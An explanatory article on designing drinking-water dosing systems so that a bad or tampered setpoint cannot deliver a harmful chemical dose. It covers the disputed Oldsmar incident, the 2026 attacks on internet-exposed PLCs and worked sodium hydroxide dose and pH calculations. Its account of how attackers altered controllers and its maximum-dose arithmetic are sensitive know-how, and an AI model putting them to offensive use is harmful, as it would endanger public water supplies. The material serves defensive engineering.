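# Limiting chemical dosing capacity in water treatment against setpoint tampering

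## How a setpoint becomes a dose of chemical

Limiting dosing capacity means building a drinking-water plant so that its equipment cannot add a dangerous amount of chemical to the water, whatever value is entered on the control screen. Treatment plants add chemicals around the clock, and at many of them a computer adjusts the amount to reach a setpoint, a target value set by an operator or a program. Operators can mistype setpoints, programs can miscalculate them, and intruders who gain access to the control screen can change them. In February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setpoint at Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and accounts still differ on whether an intruder or an employee changed it. In April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FBI and two other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting,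 control equipment at American water systems (EPA, 2026).

The harm a bad setpoint can do depends on how much chemical the plant's pumps, tanks and pipes can deliver.

### What a plant adds, and why

River water carries clay and organic matter too fine to settle. A coagulant, usually an aluminum or iron salt, makes the particles clump so that they sink or catch in a filter. A disinfectant such as sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach, kills microbes. Sodium hydroxide (caustic soda, or lye) makes acidic water less acidic, so that it corrodes pipes less. Many plants add fluoride to protect teeth. *Chemical Feed System Design* (Ludwigson, 2022) also lists softening, odor control and several other uses. The US Army Corps of Engineers' template for military projects, *Water and Wastewater Chemical Feed Systems* (2017), covers twelve kinds of feed system.

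Dose is the mass of chemical added per volume of water, measured in milligrams per liter (mg/L). For dilute water, this equals parts per million. Most of these chemicals work within a range of doses. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, fluoride and chlorine are effective in treatment but dangerous in excess. So is sodium hydroxide, which burns skin in strong solution.

### From the screen to the tap

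To raise the sodium hydroxide dose from 30 to 40 mg/L, an operator types 40 at the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen for reading values and changing setpoints. The HMI sends the number to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that drives pumps and valves. The PLC reads the water flow from a meter on the main pipe, calculates how much sodium hydroxide solution is needed at that flow, and sends an electrical signal to a metering pump, which delivers a small, adjustable and repeatable flow of chemical.

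The dosing pump draws chemical solution from a tank and pushes it through a narrow pipe to the injection point, where it enters the water. The treated water collects in a storage tank called the clearwell, and other pumps then send it through the mains to customers' taps. A short burst of overdosed water partly dilutes in the clearwell and takes time to pass through, and in that time somebody may notice. The amount of dilution and delay depends on the clearwell's size, how full it is and how well its water mixes.

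The number 40 could also have come from a fixed schedule, a learned controller (a program that chooses doses by a rule fitted to data), or an intruder, and the rest of the chain would be the same. EPA's *Cybersecurity for the Water Sector* warns that unauthorized remote users can view and adjust real-time settings through HMIs that a utility has left unsecured.

### How a metering pump sets its flow

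Most metering pumps push out a fixed volume at each stroke. In a piston or plunger pump a rod slides in a cylinder; in a diaphragm pump a flexible disc bulges in and out. Ball valves on either side keep the liquid moving one way. The flow is therefore

pump flow = volume per stroke × strokes per minute

and there are two things to adjust. Stroke length is how far the piston or diaphragm travels, which fixes the volume per stroke. Stroke rate is how often it travels. Where a motor drives the pump through gears, changing the motor speed changes the stroke rate; in many small pumps an electromagnet fires each stroke and a circuit sets the rate directly. A pump that moves 5 mL at full stroke and makes 100 strokes a minute delivers 500 mL/min. Halve the stroke length and it delivers 250. Halve the rate as well and it delivers 125.

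A peristaltic pump uses rollers to squeeze chemical through a flexible tube. It has no stroke, so the flow depends on the tube's bore and the motor's speed.

Any of these adjustments may be made by hand with a knob or by a wired signal, and the same pump model is often available with either. In a common arrangement, an operator sets stroke length with a knob on the pump body and the PLC controls speed.

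Buyers tend to want pumps with a wide range. USACE asks for accuracy within 2 percent over a range of 100 to 1, from the pump's required maximum down to its minimum. Engineers call this ratio turndown. A wide turndown lets one pump serve both a winter night and a summer afternoon, but it also lets a pump working near the bottom of its range increase its output almost a hundredfold. Working pumps may not be accurate over that whole range. Satterfield's *Calibrating Liquid Feed Pumps* advises operators to calibrate only between 10 and 90 percent of the setting, because accuracy falls off at both ends.

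### The dose formula

One line of arithmetic connects the pump to the water:

dose = pump flow × solution strength ÷ water flow

The dose is in mg/L when pump flow is in mL/min, solution strength is in mg of chemical per mL, and water flow is in L/min. Satterfield gives the example of a small plant that treats 80 gallons a minute (about 303 L/min) and feeds a solution containing half a pound of chemical per gallon (about 60 mg/mL). He times the pump at several settings to find its flow, then converts each flow into a dose.

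| Pump setting | Pump flow (mL/min) | Dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 141 | 27.9 |
| 50% | 229 | 45.3 |
| 70% | 317 | 62.8 |
| 90% | 405 | 80.2 |

In this plant, the operator's change from 30 to 40 mg/L in the last example would raise the pump's output from about 152 to about 202 mL/min, or from roughly 32 to 44 percent on the dial. The points lie on a straight line, but extending it to a setting of 0 gives 9 mL/min instead of zero, which is a good reason to calibrate a pump and not trust the dial.

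At 100 percent, the line gives a pump output of about 449 mL/min, which produces a dose of about 89 mg/L. If someone entered Oldsmar's setpoint of 11,100 mg/L at this plant, the formula would call for 56 liters of solution a minute, about 125 times what the pump can deliver. The pump would run at full output, and the dose would stop at about 89 mg/L. This is the maximum deliverable dose, the highest dose the installed equipment can produce at a given water flow, regardless of the setpoint. The example uses Satterfield's pump and does not describe the equipment at Oldsmar. Whether 89 mg/L would be safe depends on the chemical and the water.

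However, the ceiling also depends on the strength of the solution and the water flow. Satterfield advises operators who need more than 90 mg/L to mix the solution at one pound per gallon instead of half a pound, which doubles the ceiling without changing the pump. Halving the water flow while the pump runs at its maximum rate also doubles it.

Solution can also run straight through the pump, even after it has stopped, if the pressure at the injection point is too low compared with the pressure on the suction side. USACE therefore requires a back-pressure valve on the discharge pipe unless the injection pressure is at least 5 psi higher than the suction pressure. Without that valve, "pump flow" in the formula can exceed the maximum flow on the pump's nameplate.

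### Following the flow, or following the water

Demand for water changes through the day, so a chemical pump running at one speed would overdose at night and underdose during the morning peak. Plants usually avoid this with flow-paced feed, in which the PLC multiplies the dose setpoint by the measured water flow, divides by the solution strength, and adjusts the pump to match. If the water flow doubles, the chemical flow also doubles and the dose stays the same.

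In feedback control, an analyzer measures the treated water downstream of the injection point, and the controller raises or lowers the chemical feed according to how far the reading is from the setpoint. If the analyzer is a pH probe, for example, the setpoint is a pH rather than a dose. Feedback can correct for things that flow pacing misses, such as a weak batch of solution or a change in the river water, but it is slower because dosed water has to reach the probe before the controller can respond. Plants can combine the two, using flow pacing to set most of the dose and feedback to adjust it.

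Neither method caps the dose. Both adjust the pump within its range, and each depends on the accuracy of its instrument. If a fouled probe reads too low, the sodium hydroxide pump will speed up until it reaches any limit it has. Under flow pacing, a flow meter that reads too high also speeds up the pump.

If the water stops while the chemical keeps coming, the dose becomes enormous, because it is the chemical feed rate divided by a water flow near zero. Among its simpler, semiautomatic schemes, USACE includes a flow switch in the water pipe, upstream of the injectors, that starts and stops the chemical pump with the water. The switch is crude, but it deals with a failure that a careful setpoint does not prevent.

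### Cyber-informed engineering

Anderson and Price argued in *Cyber-Informed Engineering* (2015) that traditional safety analysis, which begins with equipment failure and human error, leaves out the intelligent attacker. Such an attacker can use a trusted system's own functions to do something outside its design, without any equipment failing, and may show the operator false readings in the meantime. Their employer, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, developed the idea into a method called cyber-informed engineering (CIE). CIE means designing the physical plant so that a compromised control system cannot cause the worst consequences. The engineer starts from the consequence, here caustic water at the tap, identifies the equipment that makes it possible, and changes that equipment.

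Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues (2017) set out the method in eleven elements in a later report, also titled *Cyber-Informed Engineering*. They wrote for nuclear facilities, but their definition applies easily to other industries because it includes techniques that eliminate cyber risk "via traditional engineering methods". The water industry has since taken up the method, and *Water Sector Cybersecurity Risk Management Guidance*, from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), now has a section on it.

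A more elaborate variant, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), is aimed at attackers with a state's resources. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, traces it to a 2016 project with $300,000 of seed money. Researchers at the laboratory had by then spent years closing vulnerabilities in energy systems and had concluded that patching every one was impossible. In its founding paper of that year Idaho National Laboratory started from the premise that any organization an advanced adversary targets will be compromised. Four steps follow:

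1. Decide which functions must not fail and which events would be worst.
2. Map the systems and devices that those functions depend on.
3. Work out, as an attacker would, how someone could bring the worst event about.
4. Remove the means of doing it.

Walker (2021), writing in *OT/ICS Security* the day before the Oldsmar event, advised water utilities to imagine the worst consequence an attacker could cause and then build a physical safeguard against it.

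In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021) found much to like in the method but was disappointed that it is not primarily about reducing consequences, given how heavily its promoters had relied on the claim that a skilled attacker will always get in. The laboratory's own descriptions tend to support his criticism. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, describes the fourth step as removing or disrupting "digital attack paths", which makes the bad event harder to cause but no less severe. A smaller pump leaves those paths open but limits how much chemical an attacker can dose. Both belong to CIE in the broad sense, but only the smaller pump still helps once the attacker is in. Oberhaus also reports a successful first trial at Florida Power and Light and more than 35 engagements with utilities and defense sites, which shows demand for CCE but not how much harm it has prevented.

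### Limits in software and limits in hardware

A plant can limit its dose in two places. A software limit is a bound on a setpoint, or on its rate of change, in the program of an HMI, a PLC or an optimizer. For example, the HMI might reject any sodium hydroxide setpoint above 60 mg/L. Such limits are cheap, easy to adjust and very good at catching typing errors. But they are held in the same kind of system as the setpoint, so someone with enough access to change the setpoint may be able to change the limit too. Anderson and colleagues make this point about functions that a vendor has only switched off in software. They want those functions secured as well, because "hackers are not bound by software configuration limitations".

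A hardware limit is a property of the equipment, such as the volume of a pump's stroke, the bore of a tube, or the amount of chemical in a tank. Someone has to physically change the equipment to raise the limit.

Ohrt, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with an invented utility serving about 500,000 people. Its older well pumps have relays, electrically operated switches, that stop anyone from turning a pump off and on so fast that the impeller shears from its shaft. The newer wells use a timer in the PLC program instead. Nobody would notice the difference in normal operation, but an adversary could defeat the program, so the utility adds relays to these wells. It also plans a hardwired relay for each chemical dosing system at its well sites, so that nobody can switch the feed pumps on or off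 through the control network. This relay controls only whether a pump runs. If the pump's speed is still set over the network, an adversary can still change the dose while the pump is running.

Hardware and software limits can be hard to tell apart, because equipment that looks purely mechanical may contain software. The useful test is whether anything sent over the network can raise the limit. A motor drive may hold its top speed as a stored parameter that can be rewritten. A stroke-length knob is a hardware limit if it can only be turned by hand, but not if a motor can turn it on command. Chemical Engineering mentions the "feed limits" built into modern feed systems, and a buyer would want to know which kind they are.

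Nobody can raise a hardware limit quickly when the water needs more chemical. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* says that a pipe can have a physical limit that prevents unsafe levels of lye, but notes that most utilities do not want a suboptimal amount in their finished water either. Doses below the physical limit can still be wrong, so software and the people who watch it have to keep them right.

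## What happened at Oldsmar and what is disputed

Oldsmar is a small city near Tampa, Florida, whose water treatment plant serves about 15,000 people. On Friday, February 5, 2021, the plant's sodium hydroxide setpoint jumped, and an operator restored it within minutes. No harmful water reached customers. The officials who have spoken publicly about the case agree on these facts but disagree about who or what changed the setpoint.

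### February 5, hour by hour

The clock times come from Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for CyOTE, a US Department of Energy program that studies past incidents for early signs of attack.

At about 8:00 a.m. an operator noticed the mouse cursor on his screen move slightly. He was not concerned, because supervisors and other staff often connected remotely to monitor the plant.

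At about 1:30 p.m. the cursor moved again, and the operator watched it cross the HMI and raise the setpoint from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Pinellas County Sheriff Bob Gualtieri told reporters that the episode lasted three to five minutes (Pereira, 2021, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*). He said that the intruder then left the system and the operator "immediately reduced the level back to the appropriate amount of 100". Staff disabled the remote-access program and notified the authorities.

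The operator reversed the change before the plant's software had detected it, so the incident that afternoon did not test whatever alarms the plant had.

### The 24 to 36 hours

Gualtieri announced the incident on February 8. He said that the public had never been in danger, because the affected water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the same estimate to plant officials and adds that the plant had redundancies and alarms to warn staff of dangerous chemical levels. FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago* reports that Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time, later disputed that there had been an attack, but that he too said redundancies would have kept dangerous water out of the system.

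No calculation is given for the estimate. It is probably the time water spends in the plant's clearwell and other storage, which would be shorter when demand is high or the tanks are half empty. Storage delays the chemical but does not remove any of it. The delay was useful at Oldsmar because somebody had already noticed the change. If the pump had delivered 11,100 mg/L for five minutes and that water had mixed evenly with the rest of a day's production, the day's average dose would have risen by about 38 mg/L. An hour at the same setting would have raised it by about 460 mg/L, and after a full day there would have been no normal water left to dilute the rest. Real tanks mix unevenly, so some customers would have received more than the average.

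The alarms are harder to judge because the laboratory does not specify what they measured, or whether any could stop the chemical feed as well as sound a warning.

Officials and experts also differed on how much harm the change could have done. The laboratory calls 11,100 parts per million a lethal level that could cause burns, serious tissue damage or death if swallowed. Water quality experts said at the time that the change would not have killed any of the city's customers, the Tampa Bay Times reported in 2023. The two claims may be compatible, since the first is about drinking water at the full dose and the second is about the water that would have come out of the taps.

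### An intruder or an employee

At the press conference, Gualtieri expressed no doubt. "Somebody hacked into the system," he said, adding that it had happened twice. The FBI and the Secret Service joined the investigation. Later that month, federal agencies issued an advisory suggesting that the intruder got in through a remote-access program, poor password security or an outdated version of Windows.

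Idaho National Laboratory also describes an intruder, whom it calls "the adversary". In its reconstruction, the intruder very likely exploited shared passwords and an old operating system, and reached the HMI through TeamViewer, a desktop-sharing program that staff also used. The laboratory lists 23 "observables", signs of the intrusion that staff might have noticed, including successful logons at 8:00 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. It compiled the list from public sources and expert analysis, not from its own examination of the computers, although the logon times look like entries from the plant's logs. The report also contains small errors, such as putting six and a half hours between two events that were five and a half hours apart by the clock, and giving the new setpoint as 11,000 in an appendix. It carefully arranges what officials said in 2021 and adds little independent support for the claim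 that there was an intruder. The laboratory has not updated the report since December 2022, so it does not cover later developments.

On March 20, 2023, Braithwaite told a panel at a public administration conference that the incident was a "non-event", according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*. He said that after four months the FBI had found "no evidence of any access from the outside" and thought the likely cause was the employee everyone had praised for catching the change, who had been "banging on his keyboard". The employee probably had not realized what he had done. He fixed it in two minutes and reported it, and the city did not fire him.

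Braithwaite also explained how the intruder story could have started. The plant had five computers with remote access, set up for a consultant. When detectives learned of this, he said, they assumed that somebody had used it. He said the FBI concluded that the intrusion "didn't happen", but he did not blame the sheriff, who he thought was trying to raise awareness of a real threat.

The FBI declined to comment on the case in March. In April, after the Tampa Bay Times asked about Braithwaite's remarks, the FBI's Tampa office issued a statement. Spokesperson Andrea Aprea wrote that in its investigation the FBI "was not able to confirm" that the incident "was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion of Oldsmar". She did not answer questions about when the investigation had ended or whether the FBI had shared its results with the city.

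Some news coverage overstated this statement. The Tampa Bay Times paraphrased it to mean that the FBI had found no evidence of a cyberattack. ABC Action News went further and reported that the FBI, like Braithwaite, now said no attack had happened. The FBI's words support neither version. Investigators may be unable to confirm an intrusion because none happened or because the records are missing or ambiguous. Even a finding of no evidence would not prove that no attack happened, because an intruder using a valid password and the staff's usual remote-access program might leave few unusual traces. The word "targeted" also leaves open the possibility that an intruder found the plant by chance, though Aprea did not say whether the FBI meant it that way.

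The public knows the FBI's employee theory only through Braithwaite, who had some reason to prefer a keyboard error to a break-in while he was in charge. But he also volunteered that the plant had many vulnerabilities and that he should have been held accountable, which someone protecting his reputation would not usually say. The sheriff made his announcement three days after the event, which left little time for forensic work. His office told reporters in 2023 that its case was still open, and it has released no records.

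A typing slip could have produced 11100 by adding two stray 1s in front of 100, but an intruder could also have typed it. A slip does not explain why the operator saw the cursor moving, although a supervisor checking in remotely could account for the movement in the morning. The employee is more likely than an intruder to have caused the change, mainly because a four-month federal investigation did not confirm an intruder, but the public record does not establish who moved the cursor.

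### Whether the pump could have obeyed

It is also unclear whether the plant could have delivered anything close to 11,100 mg/L. Calculating the maximum dose requires the sodium hydroxide pump's capacity, the solution strength and the water flow that day. Idaho National Laboratory gives none of these figures, and neither do the press reports of what Gualtieri, Braithwaite and the FBI said.

To raise the dose from 100 mg/L to 11,100 mg/L at the same water flow and solution strength, the pump would have had to deliver 111 times as much solution. A pump with the 100-to-1 turndown that USACE asks for could reach 10,000 mg/L if 100 mg/L was the bottom of its range. A pump that used a fifth of its capacity to deliver 100 mg/L could reach only 500 mg/L. A standby pump running alongside would double either figure. On this rough estimate, a dose of 11,100 mg/L was probably more than the plant could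 have delivered, though its brackish groundwater called for a wide range of doses and may have led its designers to buy a larger pump than most. A dose far below 11,100 mg/L could still have been dangerous.

Two federal agencies, a sheriff's office and state technology officers looked into the incident, and the published accounts are mostly about passwords, software and cursor movements. Strangely, they leave out the size of the pump, which would have shown how close the city came to harm.

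### Which lessons depend on the cause

Some of the advice that followed Oldsmar helps only against outsiders. Individual passwords, a second login step and a ban on desktop-sharing programs might well have stopped an intruder, but they would not have stopped an authorized employee from entering the wrong dose. A prompt to confirm that the dose should be multiplied by 111 would probably have caught an employee's mistake, but an intruder would have confirmed the change.

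The money went largely to cybersecurity. Braithwaite recalled that other city managers in the area thanked him for months, because any request for more cybersecurity funding had become "an absolute yes". He admitted that Oldsmar's plant had weaknesses that needed fixing. But if the FBI's theory, as he reported it, is right, cities were responding to an attack that never happened, and a plant could have spent its share of the money without making the same keyboard error any less likely.

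A control screen that accepts a setpoint of 11,100 is faulty no matter who typed it, because no drinking water needs a dose that Idaho National Laboratory calls lethal. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that control systems already check operators' input against equipment specifications. It says the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wants setpoints chosen by AI to be checked the same way and rejected if they fall outside equipment limits. If Oldsmar's system had such a check, it still accepted 11,100.

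The case for limiting the pump is the same whether an intruder or the operator changed the setpoint. In both accounts, the only safeguard that acted was the operator, who happened to be looking at the screen. If he had been elsewhere in the plant, or had made the change by mistake and not noticed, the city would have had to rely on its untested alarms and a pump of unknown size.

### The 2026 attacks on exposed controllers

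There is much less doubt that outsiders broke into American water systems in 2026. They could reach the PLCs directly, without taking over an operator's screen. Many utilities had connected these controllers to the internet, often through cellular modems, so that staff could look after remote sites.

The July 22 update to FBI and CISA's April warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), added advice on finding malicious changes in reusable blocks of PLC code. It also extended the warning beyond Rockwell Automation to Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other manufacturers.

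Four days later, on the night of Sunday, July 26, attackers began hitting about 30 water systems in Minnesota. A state police memo said they were likely trying to cause a loss of pressure and possibly contamination as a result, according to Lyngaas, in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*. In the small city of Braham, the attackers disabled the computerized controls, which shut down the well and the treatment plant until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their water running by hand, and Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Officials in all four places said the water remained safe, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

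By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers connected to two older models of Rockwell programmable logic controller (PLC), the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and changed their passwords and IP addresses. Other machines on a network use a device's IP address to find it, so the operators' screens lost contact with the PLC after the change, and the new password kept staff from getting back in. The harm depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could run the site by hand.

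Some utilities lost pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure is itself a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued one such notice after a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

Sources count the attacks differently. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July, a count of targeted systems rather than disrupted utilities. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used public coverage to list 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in Alabama, South Dakota, Oregon, Arkansas and Utah, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water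 Infrastructure* (2026). CSIS rated one Georgia attack, which locked out operators and shut down a pump station, as medium and all the others as lower. Clayton County's water authority, however, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was still waiting to learn the cause of its own outage (*Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*).

Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers chose Minnesota for its role in that year's elections. The FBI and EPA offer another possible explanation. Several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties, so a method that worked at one utility could work at its neighbors.

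#### Who did it

American officials have leaned toward Iran without making a formal finding. Lyngaas reported that, at the end of July, they were treating Iran as one suspect and were wary of false flags. A few days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence officials considered Iran the likely culprit but had not reached a definitive conclusion. CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* also points to Iran, but warns that Iranian groups publicize attacks even where the impact is exaggerated. The CyberAv3ngers claim is therefore weak evidence on its own.

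In mid-November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still described the link as "suspected". Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian government hackers had targeted water and other sectors since the war began in February. That claim is broader than saying they carried out the July attacks.

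The most detailed technical work is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on November 30 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building up a changing fleet of rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. To a utility, a connection from one of these servers could look like an engineer doing routine work.

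#### Whether anyone changed a dose

Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert of July 30 mentions altered chemical dosing, and Lyngaas reported at the time that no utility had found contamination. The CSIS list, as Small Wars Journal summarizes it, includes no dosing case either. The known damage came from stopped pumps, lost pressure and operators being unable to see their equipment.

The attackers may still have been able to change a dose, since PLCs also control chemical feed. At least one organization found its PLC programs altered at several sites, but the FBI and EPA do not say what equipment those programs controlled. Unit 42 says the attackers could rewrite control logic and change the values on operators' screens. Citing CISA, it adds that they also altered safety logic and degraded alarms. CSIS attributes to Iran an earlier attempt, in April 2020, to poison Israeli water by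 raising chlorine levels.

Such an attack would remove the protection that worked at Oldsmar, where an operator noticed a wrong number because his screen was accurate. It would also bypass any limit set in the HMI, because the attacker would already be inside the PLC that receives the HMI's numbers. The opportunity for such an attack remains. The security company Securin counted 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers still reachable online on November 17, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*.

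The FBI and EPA recommend, among other remedies, a key switch on the PLC. In the "run" position, the switch blocks changes to the program, and nobody can turn a physical switch remotely. But a PLC has to accept new setpoints while it runs, so the switch doesn't prevent changes to the dose.

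## Working out the harmful dose and the worst dose the plant can deliver

A utility that cannot rule out a bad setpoint can still work out how much harm one could do. It lists every chemical the plant adds, finds the level at which each one harms people or pipes, calculates the maximum dose of each that the plant can deliver, and compares the two numbers. If the plant can deliver a harmful dose, the public's safety depends on a person or device detecting a bad setpoint in time.

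### Listing what could go wrong

The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's design rules (MassDEP, 2016) classify a chemical as "critical" if feeding too much or too little of it could endanger the public. Critical chemicals include most disinfectants, most pH adjusters, such as sodium hydroxide, and hydrofluosilicic acid, which adds fluoride. Sodium bicarbonate (baking soda) is exempt.

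Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how each feed could fail dangerously. In a hazard and operability study, one such method, a team takes deviations such as "no flow" or "high pressure", traces each one to its causes and consequences, and looks for safeguards. The team then ranks the results by severity and likelihood.

Analysts tend to exclude deliberate misuse when they assess likelihood. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six methods for Idaho National Laboratory. It found that analysts treat causes as chance events and often discard any scenario that needs several independent failures, because the combined probability is low. Analysts may also dismiss the failure of a very dependable safeguard as unrealistic.

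Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions gives the wrong answer when an intruder controls the PLC, because the intruder does not have to wait for them to coincide. Suppose that on any given night there is a one in a hundred chance of each of three conditions: the caustic pump runs at full speed, the water flow is unusually low, and the pH alarm is dead. If the three are independent, they coincide one night in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. A team considering only accidents could reasonably leave that case out.

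In cyber-informed engineering, teams consider an event's consequences before its likelihood or cause. In the *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024), a training exercise about a fictional small utility, participants list up to five high-consequence events and pick the worst. They do not have to consider at first how likely each event is, or whether a digital failure or an attack could cause it. For a dosing system, the entry might be "caustic pump at full output while water flow is at its lowest", and the team would go straight to calculating the dose.

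The pumps and tanks have a finite capacity, so a team can calculate the worst dose in an afternoon. This makes dosing an easier case than most for a team that ignores likelihood, which could otherwise keep imagining disasters indefinitely. The utility can consider likelihood later, when it decides how much to spend. It also has reason to distrust the multiplied probabilities even where nobody intends harm, because real accidents have often combined two or three failures.

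### The level that does harm

Sodium hydroxide raises the water's pH, a scale of acidity and alkalinity on which each unit is a tenfold change. EPA recommends a pH between 6.5 and 8.5 for drinking water, and the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Secondary Chemical Standards* sets the same range. These limits are mainly meant to control taste, deposits and corrosion. The World Health Organization gave 6.5 to 9.5 as the usual best range in *pH in Drinking-water* (2007) and considered a health-based limit unnecessary. Some cities deliberately exceed these ranges to keep lead from dissolving out of old pipes. Providence, Rhode Island, distributed water at pH 10.2, according to Health Canada (2015).

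A pH of 9 is therefore a compliance problem in Massachusetts, but injury occurs at higher levels. The clearest official figures are in MassDEP's *Immediate Action Levels for Water Treatment Plant Chemicals* (2011), which lists the levels at which operators should warn the public not to drink or use the water. The upper action level for pH is 11, above which water can irritate eyes and aggravate skin disorders. Reported injuries from swallowing alkaline solutions at pH 12.5 and above include serious tissue damage and ulcers of the esophagus.

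High pH can also damage pipes. Health Canada warns that water above pH 10.4 can strip the zinc coating from galvanized pipe, although it does not say how long that takes. A utility with a lot of galvanized pipe might choose 10.4 as its upper pH limit.

These thresholds are rough. WHO points out that pH alone does not determine the harm, since people eat vinegar, which has a pH of 2.8. Harm also depends on the amount of acid or alkali present, the length of contact and the person's sensitivity.

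For fluoride and chlorine, the official limits are concentrations. The routine limits in this table are the federal ones that MassDEP quoted in 2011.

| Chemical fed | What the plant measures | Routine limit | MassDEP action level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium hydroxide | pH | 6.5 to 8.5 | above 11 |
| Fluoride compounds | Fluoride | 4 mg/L | 10 mg/L |
| Sodium hypochlorite | Free chlorine | 4 mg/L, as a yearly average | 25 mg/L |

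There is also a lower, secondary federal standard of 2 mg/L for fluoride, to protect children's developing teeth.

EPA set the routine limits for fluoride and chlorine for people who drink the water for years, and a single chlorine sample can legally exceed 4 mg/L if the yearly average stays below it. MassDEP therefore rejected 4 mg/L as an emergency trigger. It wanted an action level close to the concentration at which harm begins, so that a utility would not shut off a town's water over a brief, harmless rise.

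That is sensible for an alarm, but it makes the action level a poor design target. A plant whose worst possible dose is exactly 25 mg/L of chlorine has almost no margin. The designer should aim for a worst dose well below the action level, but accept that it will usually exceed the routine limit, because the plant needs some spare capacity for when conditions are bad.

### The example plant

The example plant is invented, and its numbers are not Oldsmar's. It treats 300 m³ of water an hour and stores it in a clearwell that holds 5,000 m³, or nearly 17 hours of production. It feeds sodium hydroxide as a 50 percent solution, which contains 0.765 kg of sodium hydroxide per liter. Its normal dose is 100 mg/L.

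The dose formula gives the pump flow. A dose of 100 mg/L is 100 grams per cubic meter, so a water flow of 300 m³ an hour needs 30 kg of sodium hydroxide an hour. The solution contains 0.765 kg of sodium hydroxide per liter, so the pump must deliver 39 L/h. A dose of 11,100 mg/L would need 3,330 kg an hour, or about 4,350 L/h of solution.

Calculating pH from a dose requires an assumption about the water. In pure water, 100 mg/L of sodium hydroxide would give a pH of 11.4, and MassDEP would tell people not to use the water. A plant that adds 100 mg/L every day must therefore have acidic water that neutralizes most of it. In natural water the acid is mostly dissolved carbon dioxide. Together with bicarbonate and carbonate, it forms the main buffer, the substances that resist changes in pH.

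Assume that the plant's raw water contains 110 mg/L of carbon dioxide and 61 mg/L of bicarbonate. In chemists' units, which count molecules, that is 2.5 and 1 millimoles per liter. One millimole of sodium hydroxide weighs 40 mg. The chemical then acts in three stages:

1. The first 100 mg/L (2.5 millimoles) turns the carbon dioxide into bicarbonate. The pH rises from about 6.0 to 8.3.
2. The next 140 mg/L (3.5 millimoles) turns nearly all the bicarbonate into carbonate. The pH rises to about 10.9.
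3. The buffer is now spent, and almost all further sodium hydroxide stays in the water as free alkali.

At 11,100 mg/L, the plant would add 277.5 millimoles per liter, and the buffer would absorb only 6 of them. That would leave 0.2715 moles per liter, so the pH would be 14 + log₁₀(0.2715), or about 13.4.

| Dose (mg/L) | 50% solution at 300 m³/h (L/h) | pH in the example plant's water | pH in pure water |
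|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 39 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| 255 | 100 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 1,500 | 588 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 11,100 | 4,350 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The calculation uses constants for 25 °C and treats the solution as ideal, which makes the highest pH values slightly too high. It also ignores the minerals that would settle out of hard water and remove some of the alkali.

The harmful dose for this plant is thus about 255 mg/L if the limit is pH 11, only two and a half times the normal dose. Documented injury begins near 1,500 mg/L. Buffering raises the lower threshold considerably, since pure water would reach pH 11 at 40 mg/L. It makes very little difference at 1,500 mg/L and a negligible one at 11,100 mg/L, so a utility cannot count on its water's chemistry to absorb a gross overdose.

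Instead of relying on this arithmetic, a chemist can add measured amounts of sodium hydroxide to a jar of the plant's own water and read the pH. The test should use the least buffered water the plant ever treats, because the harmful dose is lowest for that water. Health Canada notes that water with little dissolved carbon is especially prone to swings in pH.

### The worst case comes at low flow

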